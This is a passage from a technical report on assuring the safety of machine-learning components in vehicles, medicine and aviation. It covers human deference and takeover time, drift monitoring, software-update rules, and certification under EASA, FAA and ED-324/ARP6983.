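The person's task doesn't get steadily easier as the level rises. At Level 2, the person has to keep watching a system that is nearly always right, and at Level 3A, they may have to take charge suddenly when they haven't been watching. EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Aviation has little experience to show whether people can do either job with AI. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that no AI-based system with a medium level of automation is yet active in aviation operations. The best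 evidence therefore comes from hospitals and driving simulators.

### When people defer to the component

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

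| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

As with the shuttle's laser scanner, the safety calculation must use the person's failure rate when the component is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were wrong in 20% of cases when the suggestion was right and 80% when it was wrong. An engineer who used the 20% figure would let the component make four times as many errors as it should.

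The experiment doesn't show that AI makes screening worse overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. If the software is good enough, readers can defer to it too often and still find more cancers than they would without it.

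People can also trust a component too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases, either with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, but the model alone scored 92%. A manufacturer therefore has to test the person and the model together, because it can't infer their joint performance from the accuracy of either one.

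Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors despite their training in AI, so training may not be enough to prevent deference.

### Too little time to take over

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control after the car signalled them to. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those doing another task. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

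Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) detects a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. The car will reach the lorry in 5 seconds, so more than half of the busy drivers would hit it before they had resumed control. The rest would not have enough room to stop. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 64 metres, so the driver must start braking within the first 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds. The fastest of the busy drivers needed about 3.2 seconds to take over, so with those response times all of them would crash.

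The drivers in the experiment faced no emergency and could take their time, so some would probably react faster to a lorry. But in *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), drivers given 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than those given 7 seconds and generally made worse decisions.

A design that relies on the driver here has no real fallback, even if the manual includes an instruction to stay alert, so the car has to brake by itself. Handing over to a driver makes more sense when the car can detect the need well in advance, such as when the map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres.

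### Losing the skill to take over

A person with plenty of time may still be out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for spotting polyps during bowel examinations. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

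The study is observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the software was off, which would still matter to the patients they examined then.

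*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice, which is the usual suggestion. But the Polish doctors already had plenty of practice without AI, because the centres switched the software on or off according to the date. In the second period, 47% of the 1,382 examinations the study counted took place without AI, and the detection rate still fell. Practice may need feedback to work, such as a second doctor who reviews the recording and points out what the first one missed. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American there is no established solution yet.

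### Writing the person's role into requirements

Requirements for the person's role need the same kind of numbers as requirements for the component. These are again invented:

| Subject | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The car shall ask the driver to take over at least 30 seconds before it needs them. If they do not respond, it shall stop safely by itself. | All of at least 59 drivers, busy with everyday tasks, regain stable control within 30 seconds |
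| Override | Pressing the brake or turning the wheel shall return control within 0.2 seconds, even if the component has frozen. | Testers freeze the component at random moments and time the response |
| Alert rate | Drivers shall receive no more than one needless takeover request in 10 hours, and at least half of all requests shall be necessary. | Reviewers classify every request on recorded drives |
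| Training | Before using the software on patients, a radiologist shall read 100 archived scans, including 20 with wrong suggestions, and correct at least 16 of those. | An examiner scores the readings; the radiologist does not know which suggestions are wrong |

If all 59 drivers in a test succeed, testers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar drivers would. The hazard calculation should then assume that the driver fails 1 time in 20. The calculation shouldn't count the driver as a safeguard against hazards that the car detects less than 30 seconds ahead. At motorway speed, a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds, so the driver wouldn't count as a safeguard against most obstacles that a camera could detect.

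The override requirement conflicts with NASA's rule that an operator must take two independent actions to override a software function. Requiring two actions protects against accidental overrides, which could be the greater danger in a spacecraft, but a driver who sees a child in the road has time for only one action.

The limit on needless requests keeps drivers from learning to ignore them. Training depends on the sector. An airline can require its pilots to practise in a simulator every year, but a carmaker can't require this of everyone who buys or borrows a car, so the car's design has to compensate for drivers' lack of such training.

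After release, NASA suggests measuring oversight by the override rate and by time-on-task, the time a person spends on each case. Either can reveal trouble. A radiologist who approves every scan within two seconds is probably not reading them. But the override rate alone can't show whether people override the right outputs. Suppose a component gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 50 are wrong, and two hospitals each override 50 of them:

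| | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Hospital B | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 5%. Hospital A's staff remove most of the errors, while hospital B would get better results without the human check. To find out which situation it is in, a hospital needs to know the right answers. It can get them by following up patients or having experts re-examine a random sample of cases, including those in which nobody overrode the component.

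Unassisted skill is harder to monitor because one person's results vary widely by chance. If a doctor's detection rate falls from 28% to 22% between two sets of 200 examinations, the uncertainty in that difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so the fall could be due to chance. A hospital could pool all its doctors' results to notice a general decline sooner, but it still wouldn't know which doctors needed more practice.

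## Validating in service and controlling changes

A component can perform worse after release, even if its model is frozen, because the conditions around it change. Continuous validation, the fourth area in Williams's framework, ordinarily means checking for this decline throughout the component's life. The usual remedy is a new version of the model, and aviation, automotive and medical regulators have different rules for releasing one.

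### Two kinds of drift

NASA distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the correct outputs. If the campus extends its shuttle's evening service, the camera takes more dark pictures, which is data drift. If the campus instead decides that shuttles must stop for geese rather than pass them slowly, as they used to, the pictures stay the same but the correct output changes, which is concept drift.

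Data drift and concept drift can both raise a frozen model's failure rate. In Pai's formula for that rate, data drift changes the probability of each input, while concept drift changes which inputs the model gets wrong.

Engineers can detect data drift without labels by comparing new inputs with old ones, but this method can't detect pure concept drift. The camera would record as many geese as before and the detector would ignore them with the same confidence, so only someone who knew the new rule could tell that the outputs were wrong.

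Correct answers can also arrive late, as when a hospital learns only years later that a scan showed an early tumour. Sometimes the component's output changes the outcome. If software warns of an infection and doctors treat the patient in time, the infection may never develop, and the warning will look like a false alarm.

### A drift test step by step

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. For the shuttle's camera, it could work like this:

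1. Choose a property that software can measure in every picture, such as average brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Draw *n* pictures at random from the data that represent conditions at release, and *m* pictures from the past week.
3. For each brightness level, calculate the share of pictures in each sample that are at or below it.
4. Find the level at which the two shares differ most, and call that difference *D*.
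5. Raise an alarm if *D* is greater than the limit below.

> limit = 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

If nothing has changed, *D* exceeds this limit about 5% of the time. With 1,000 pictures in each sample, the limit is 0.061. Suppose 12% of the older pictures have a brightness of 40 or less, compared with 21% of last week's, and the gap is smaller at every other brightness level. *D* is then 0.09, so the test raises an alarm.

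The test assumes the pictures are independent, so the sample should cover many shuttles and times of day. The older pictures should come from the same season, or the test will raise an alarm every winter. If engineers test 20 properties every week, they should expect about one false alarm a week.

With 100,000 pictures in each sample, the limit falls to 0.6 percentage points, and the test will detect differences too small to matter. Engineers should therefore also set the smallest difference that requires action. NASA leaves the choice of test and thresholds to each project.

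An alarm shows that the pictures have changed, but the detector may still handle the new ones well. To find out, engineers have to label some of them and count the detector's errors.

### How long a doubled miss rate stays hidden

Counting errors is slow when they are rare. Suppose the shuttle's detector meets its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters at release, and the rate then doubles to 2 in 10,000. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Using the normal approximation, the number of encounters needed is:

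> n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here *p₀* is the old miss rate and *p₁* is the new one. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm chance and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of noticing. The answer is about 80,000 encounters, in which the operator would expect 8 misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The alarm would go off at 13. (The approximation is slightly optimistic for such small counts. An exact calculation gives about 91,000 encounters and an alarm at 15.)

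The shuttle meets an obstacle once every ten hours, so 80,000 encounters take 800,000 operating hours. A tenfold increase in the miss rate is much easier to detect. An alarm triggered by two misses in 3,000 encounters, or 30,000 hours, has similar error rates.

| Shuttles running day and night | Time to notice a doubling | Time to notice a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 years | 2 months |
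| 200 | 5.5 months | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 17 days | 15 hours |

A small operator therefore can't validate the miss rate on its own, and the manufacturer has to collect data from every operator. It can pool data only from shuttles with the same model version and camera, which is one reason to keep exact version records. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. The 3,000-encounter check produces about one in every 27 checks, or one every 17 days with 2,000 shuttles. An alarm should usually start an investigation, not stop the whole fleet.

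The other safeguards determine whether the delay is dangerous. If the laser scanner fails independently in 1 encounter in 100, the doubled miss rate causes an average of 0.16 collisions in 800,000 hours, compared with a tolerable 0.08. But if fog impairs both devices and the scanner fails in a quarter of the encounters that the detector misses, the average is four collisions. The operator would then probably learn of the problem from an accident before the count reached 13.

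### A sepsis model in an unfamiliar hospital

Pooled data can hide a local failure. If the miss rate rises tenfold on one of 100 equally busy campuses, the fleet average rises by only 9%, so each site needs its own checks.

AI-Native PM's *Testing, evidence, and audit trails*, a guide for product managers, describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, an extreme response to infection that can kill if treated late. The vendor had validated the model on its own data. But in June 2021, a test on Michigan Medicine's patients found that the model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at the threshold in use and raised alerts for nearly one in five patients.

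If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the model would raise alerts for about 180 patients, including about 23 of the 70 with sepsis. Only one alert in eight would be correct. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss even more cases.

The model may have performed this badly at Michigan from its first day, so the result is not evidence of drift over time. The patients may have differed from the vendor's, or the same vital signs may have meant something different in that hospital's records. A drift test against the vendor's data could have detected a difference in patients, but finding the missed cases required a comparison with actual diagnoses. A hospital can make that comparison by running the model silently for a few months before showing any alerts to staff.

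### Warning signs that arrive sooner

Operators can notice some problems earlier by measuring something that happens in every encounter. For the shuttle, one candidate is the distance to the obstacle when the detector first reports it. Suppose this averages 12 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. With the same error rates as before, noticing a fall to 11 metres takes:

> n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 3 / 1)² ≈ 62 × 0.9 ≈ 56 encounters

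That is 560 operating hours, or a little over a day for 20 shuttles. The measure is useful only if shorter distances come before misses, which the developer has to show from test data. Also, if the detector stops recognising wheelchairs altogether, the measure won't show it, because the detector gives no first report for them and the average distance stays the same.

Whenever the laser scanner brakes for an obstacle that the detector has not reported, the operator learns of a probable miss without labeling hours of video. Counting these events still leaves out encounters in which both devices fail and the person jumps clear. NASA's suggestions for runtime monitoring include the distribution of the model's confidence and how often it abstains, neither of which needs labels.

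A requirement could combine these measures (the time limits are invented):

> The operator shall record every encounter in which the laser scanner or the attendant braked before the detector gave a usable report. Two reviewers shall decide within five working days whether the detector missed the obstacle. The manufacturer shall pool the results for each model version and investigate if reviewers confirm 13 or more misses in any completed block of 80,000 encounters, or if the average distance at first report falls by 1 metre at any site. The manufacturer shall be able to return every shuttle to the previous approved version within 24 hours.

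### Learning after release in aviation

EASA takes the most restrictive approach. It told Halldale that its 2025 proposal does not permit a system to keep learning during operations in certified environments. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented change process. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records.

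These are proposed rules, and EASA plans a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation regulations. The ban on learning in service is well justified. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, a fleet would soon have many different models, none of them the one that passed the tests. Their errors also couldn't be pooled as evidence about a single component.

The drawback is that a model with a known weakness stays in service while developers test its replacement. They can shorten the wait by running the new version alongside the old one, with only the old one in control. A fleet of 2,000 shuttles could collect the 300,000 hours needed for a zero-miss test in about six days. Some direct testing is still necessary because this method can't show how the vehicle would have behaved under the new version's control.

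### Software updates in road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 governs vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. It defines software as digital data and instructions, so it covers new model parameters as well as new code. It concentrates on the manufacturer's process for managing updates. An authority assesses that process and issues a certificate valid for up to three years, but can withdraw it. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes an audit-based approach in which the assessment includes interviews.

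For each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether it:

- affects a system covered by a type approval, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle design
- adds, changes or enables a function
- makes earlier test results inapplicable to the vehicle
- affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation

The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. An update that affects a type approval may require an extended or new approval. India's standard AIS 190 describes similar steps. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) explains that a manufacturer may release an update, such as a bug fix, without contacting the authority if the update does not affect the compliance of any type-approved system.

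That distinction is harder to apply to a learned component. A programmer who fixes a spelling mistake on the dashboard can show that the brakes are unaffected. Retraining a pedestrian detector to find more cyclists can change its output for any image, so the manufacturer can't rule out an effect without repeating its tests.

Regulation 156 also leaves two gaps for learned components. First, it requires a vehicle to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This rule does not cover a new model that installs correctly but misses more pedestrians than the old one, so manufacturers need a separate requirement to roll back such a model. Second, the regulation defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade software. A model that adjusted its own parameters while driving would receive no package, so it arguably would not count as updated.

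GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, from a website that tracks vehicle rules, records that the UN's vehicle standards forum has adopted amendments to the 2021 regulation. These update the provisions on software identification numbers, which link the software in a vehicle to its type approvals. These provisions help an authority establish which version a car contains, but don't limit how often that version may be wrong.

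Separate rules for fully automated driving address performance more directly. The same forum adopted them in June 2026, and they require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would be useful because a bad update can reach thousands of cars on the same day.

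### Approving medical changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers obtain approval for some changes before they make them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

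1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs their benefits and risks.

The plan is optional. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a presentation for the FDA on the previous version of the guidance, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) advise manufacturers to include only a few specific modifications that they can verify and validate. Suitable modifications include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and accepting images from another make of camera. The device must keep its intended use.

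Paulsen and colleagues give the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and is packaged with an imaging drug. The manufacturer's plan allows it to make the system faster if sensitivity (the share of real lesions it finds) and specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. After retraining, the system processes images 20% faster and performs statistically as well as before, so the manufacturer documents the change in its quality system and needs no new submission. A later version for a different dose of the drug would need a new submission, because the plan did not include that change and it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

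The plan for the faster version might contain entries like these, with invented numbers:

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Process images at least 10% faster, with the same cameras, patients and purpose |
| Protocol: data | Collect new images from at least five hospitals and keep the test images from the developers |
| Protocol: retraining | Change the model's size and parameters, but not the types of lesion it reports |
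| Protocol: evaluation | Show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 87% and specificity at least 85% |
| Protocol: release | Start with 5% of hospitals, tell users what changed, and go back to the old version if sensitivity falls below 87% |
| Impact assessment | Faster results could come with more missed faint lesions, so report those separately |

The evaluation entry needs a numerical limit because "statistically equivalent" can mean only that the test was too small to find a difference. The manufacturer needs about 620 lesions to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is at least 87% when it is really 90%.

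Manufacturers should also compare each new version with the original device. If each version could be three percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The impact assessment guards against this because the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each modification with the unmodified device and to consider the cumulative effect of all modifications.

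A plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. If drift has an unexpected cause, such as a new treatment that changes how tumours look, the remedy may fall outside the plan. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too.

The FDA is more open than EASA to learning after release. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by the current guidance, explicitly included models that software updates automatically. The practical difference may be small, because automatic updates must still meet the plan's acceptance criteria. With the limits above, a device that learned from its patients would need about 620 fresh, correctly labelled lesions to test each new version before using it.

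## Getting a component approved in aviation and space

The FDA can authorise a plan for updating a medical device because it already has a process for approving the device. Aviation authorities have a process for approving conventional equipment, but as of early December 2026 they have no published standard for learned components. A company that wants to fly one has to agree on a method with the authority for each project and fit the new evidence into the existing process.

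### How aviation approves conventional functions

Under ARP4754, the guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems, engineers first list what the aircraft has to do, then assign each function to a system and divide the system into items of software and electronic hardware. At the same time, they carry out a functional hazard assessment by asking, for each function and phase of flight, what would happen if the function were lost or went wrong without anyone noticing. The worst outcome determines the development assurance level, from A to E. Developers then follow DO-178C for software items and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

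Pai's warning system for "No Entry" signs, for example, would be level D, because losing the warning is a minor failure. If engineers connected the same network to the brakes, they would have to redo the assessment, and the level would probably rise even though the network had not changed.

These documents are not laws. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), which explains parts of the current edition, describes its contents as recommendations. DO-178C carries more weight because the FAA, in an advisory circular, and EASA, in its own guidance, have accepted it as a means of compliance. A company may propose another method but must persuade the authority that the method is good enough.

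Where no accepted method exists, the applicant and the authority negotiate one. The FAA records the result in an issue paper, and EASA uses special conditions and certification review items. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already used this route for several manufacturers' machine-learning components. Approval is therefore possible without a standard, but it is slower and harder to predict.

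### What ED-324/ARP6983 adds

The planned standard adds a layer between the system and its items. The basic unit of this layer is the machine-learning constituent, which this report calls a machine-learning component. SAE International and EUROCAE distinguish constituents that contain several items, such as a program that prepares camera images and a chip that runs the network, from those that are part of one item, such as a small network inside a larger flight-management program. A constituent's boundary shows developers where the new objectives apply and where the ordinary standards are enough.

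Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. The draft adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The main steps are:

1. Write requirements for the constituent, based on the system's requirements and safety assessment, and choose its architecture.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and divide them into training, tuning and test sets.
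3. Design and train the model.
4. Validate the requirements, and verify the data and the trained model against them.
5. Build the constituent under DO-178C and DO-254, and check that it still performs as the trained model did.

The last step compares the installed component with the trained model, which can reveal a fault that tests of individual items miss. For example, developers may train a network with 32-bit numbers and convert it to 8-bit numbers to fit the aircraft's processor. Every line of the converted program may meet its software requirements, but rounding may still shift the estimated runway position by several metres. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to make this comparison after they integrate the model into the wider software or system. An algorithm-agnostic requirement, with invented numbers, could be: "On 50,000 test images, the installed component and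 the trained model shall give positions that differ by no more than 0.1 metres."

The objectives a component must meet under the new standard depend on how badly its failure would affect the aircraft. DO-178C already works this way, with 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. The number of objectives in the new standard may still change.

The draft also addresses the problem that a learned component can be wrong without having a defect. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and they judge it by performance thresholds. If the requirement allows a runway detector to miss 1 approach in 10,000, a detector that misses at that rate is correct, and a single miss is not a bug. A mistake in the hazard assessment that made the threshold too lenient would therefore let a dangerous detector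 count as correct.

### The limits of the first issue

The August 2025 draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and ground systems for air traffic management. It applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after release. It can't be used above level C, or the equivalent levels for ground systems. It doesn't cover information security or human factors.

The cap applies to the learned item, whose level can differ from that of the whole function. ARP4754 allows different levels within a function if its parts are independent. For example, if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, designers may develop one at level A and the other at level C. A learned component could then contribute to a critical function as long as conventional equipment could prevent the catastrophe without it. Durand and colleagues similarly surrounded their runway detector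 with conventional safety layers. The designers still have to show that the parts are independent, and they can't lower the learned part's level further because it is a small piece of a larger system.

Publication has been delayed repeatedly. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The target date was 31 December 2025 on an older version of EUROCAE's page and June 2026 in the committee's August 2025 presentation. EUROCAE's current page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A company starting a project now should not rely on that date, especially as the authorities will still have to accept the standard after publication.

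The committee is also preparing reports on human factors and information security, both due by the end of 2026. Judging by their titles, these reports will assess concerns, so they may not give developers objectives to meet. A report on reinforcement learning and a set of use cases are due in June 2027. SAE International and EUROCAE also plan a second issue of the standard, which will cover more techniques.

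### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal's title, as given in the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance, and guidance material. The specifications state what an applicant must achieve, the means of compliance give accepted ways to achieve it, and the guidance explains both.

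The proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work with them, which are Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. Its main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to the accounts that EASA and the training company CAE gave to Halldale, an applicant would have to:

- assess the risks before seeking authorisation, including hazards specific to AI
- define the operational domain and show that the training, tuning and test data represent it
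- keep those datasets independent, trace their sources and check their quality
- verify performance and robustness, and address unintended behaviour and inputs from outside the domain
- make sure that users understand the system's limits and can intervene
- monitor the system in service

These requirements are algorithm-agnostic, but EASA's proposal rules out learning in service and initially restricts how critical a system may be.

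None of this is in force yet. The consultation was originally due to last three months, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September.

The second proposal, for individual domains, was also still to come. EASA's terms of reference for the work list regulations on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes, among others. The second proposal matters because a general specification has little effect until a rule for aircraft or aerodromes requires someone to meet it.

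### Working from the concept papers

Until the rules are final, applicants can use EASA's concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA states that it is not definitive guidance, but may refer to it in a certification review item, which gives it practical force in a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of its objectives:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
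|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define data-quality requirements and verify the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose measures of performance and check the model against them on independent data |
| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if the safety case relies on them |
| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs |
| LM-06 | Record every change between the trained model and the installed one, and show that none makes it worse |

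LM-04 is the most mathematical of these. Applicants can combine testing with theoretical analysis, and one standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple limit:

> true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here *n* is the number of independent test cases and α is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 10,000 cases and an α of 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. If a model is wrong in 2% of test cases, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that the model's true error rate is below about 3.2%. The result holds for any type of model, provided the developers did not use the test cases to build it and the cases come from the same conditions as real use.

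The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of model. Supporting a limit of 1 error in 10,000 takes about 150 million error-free cases with this inequality, but only about 30,000 with the exact calculation used for the shuttle. An authority that receives a numerical limit should therefore ask how the applicant derived it, since a loose formula can make a good component look unusable.

For LM-03, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used by aviation organisations, which may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A developer who tests the finished model thoroughly can therefore use ordinary training software. But if the developer skips a test because the training software is supposed to always prevent that error, the safety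 argument depends on the software.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from facts and rules) and Level 3, or advanced automation. It goes further than NPA 2025-07, which stops at Level 2, and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983, which excludes reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still describes the paper as a proposed issue on its consultation page. A company developing a learned controller for an unsupervised drone can therefore use it to see what EASA is considering, but not as an accepted means of compliance.

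Approval at the higher levels may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects approvals at Level 3B in 2050.

### The FAA starts with individual cases

The FAA prefers to learn from real applications before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it recommends using existing processes wherever they work and starting with functions where a failure would do little harm. It plans to consider "learned" AI, which stays frozen after release, before "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also aims to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design it.

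An early case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, training data and test results in a white paper. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how to show compliance for this network. The network still needed all the usual assurance, even though it was only one part of the software.

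This is a useful precedent, but an easy case, because the older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs. Testers can therefore generate as many labelled examples as they like. A runway detector has no such reference, so people have to label its images or measure the aircraft's position by other means.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. The questions on the right apply them to a similar altitude adviser:

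| Characteristic | Example question |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its suggestions match the expected ones in the data used to build and test it? |
| Behaviour | What does it suggest inside its operational design domain, and what does it do outside? |
| Expected error | How far from the best altitude will its suggestions be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for its outputs? |
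| Sensitivity | How much does the suggestion change if the fuel reading changes by 1%? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover the whole valid range of weight, temperature and wind? |

An applicant can answer all six questions without describing the model's internal structure. The questions also explain the FAA's main objection to ED-324/ARP6983, that the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The objection is reasonable, but an applicant needs evidence about both the process and the model, whichever authority it approaches first.

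Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, warn that if American and European authorities use separate methods, companies could have to certify the same component twice, and the cost might rule out machine learning altogether. They want the authorities to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under their existing safety agreement.

### Overarching Properties

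The FAA and NASA are also considering a different basis for approval, called Overarching Properties. Instead of following a fixed list of development activities, the applicant argues that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
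- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because nobody can point to the part of it that serves no requirement.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the research, but the report is not FAA policy. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle relative to the centreline. A conventional flight-management system combines the estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

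Losing the steering and steering wrongly are both catastrophic, so the researchers assumed level A. At that level, the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover the networks, because the design has no independent conventional source for the estimates.

They then traced the hazards down to the networks. A network might give a wrong answer because of noise or a tilted image, or an input filter might reject an unfamiliar image and leave the network with nothing to process. They also counted ordinary errors on familiar-looking images as failure conditions, since even a model that works as designed will sometimes be wrong. Each failure condition needs a mitigating requirement on either the learned component or the equipment that receives its output. If these requirements cover every failure condition, they argue, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect, and the component has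 innocuity.

The argument is valid only if the list of failure conditions is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. Their method is still useful because it does not require finding the purpose of each part of the network, and it focuses on what the rest of the aircraft does when the network is wrong.

### Where the runway example falls short

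The main protection against a wrong estimate is a requirement that the flight-management system announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The requirement doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts or how large a difference counts as disagreement. If the system processed one picture a second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken, ten cycles would take ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres in that time. Announcing the failure is also not enough when there is no pilot, one of the two cases considered.

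The networks could also all give the same wrong answer. The researchers used an existing model trained on 179,327 simulated pictures, and its test loss was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. If all three units ran this model, they would all perform worse in the dark, just as fog impairs both the shuttle's camera and its laser scanner. The training pictures also all came from a camera on the right wing, although the design has two other cameras.

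A stricter input filter wouldn't solve the problem. It would replace some wrong estimates with missing ones, and losing the estimates from all three units is catastrophic too. The design needs another source of position that doesn't depend on the cameras. With invented numbers, a stronger requirement could be:

> If any two position estimates differ by more than 1 metre for 0.5 seconds, or if fewer than two are available, the flight-management system shall stop using them and steer by a source that does not use a camera. When the estimates agree, the same source shall check them continuously.

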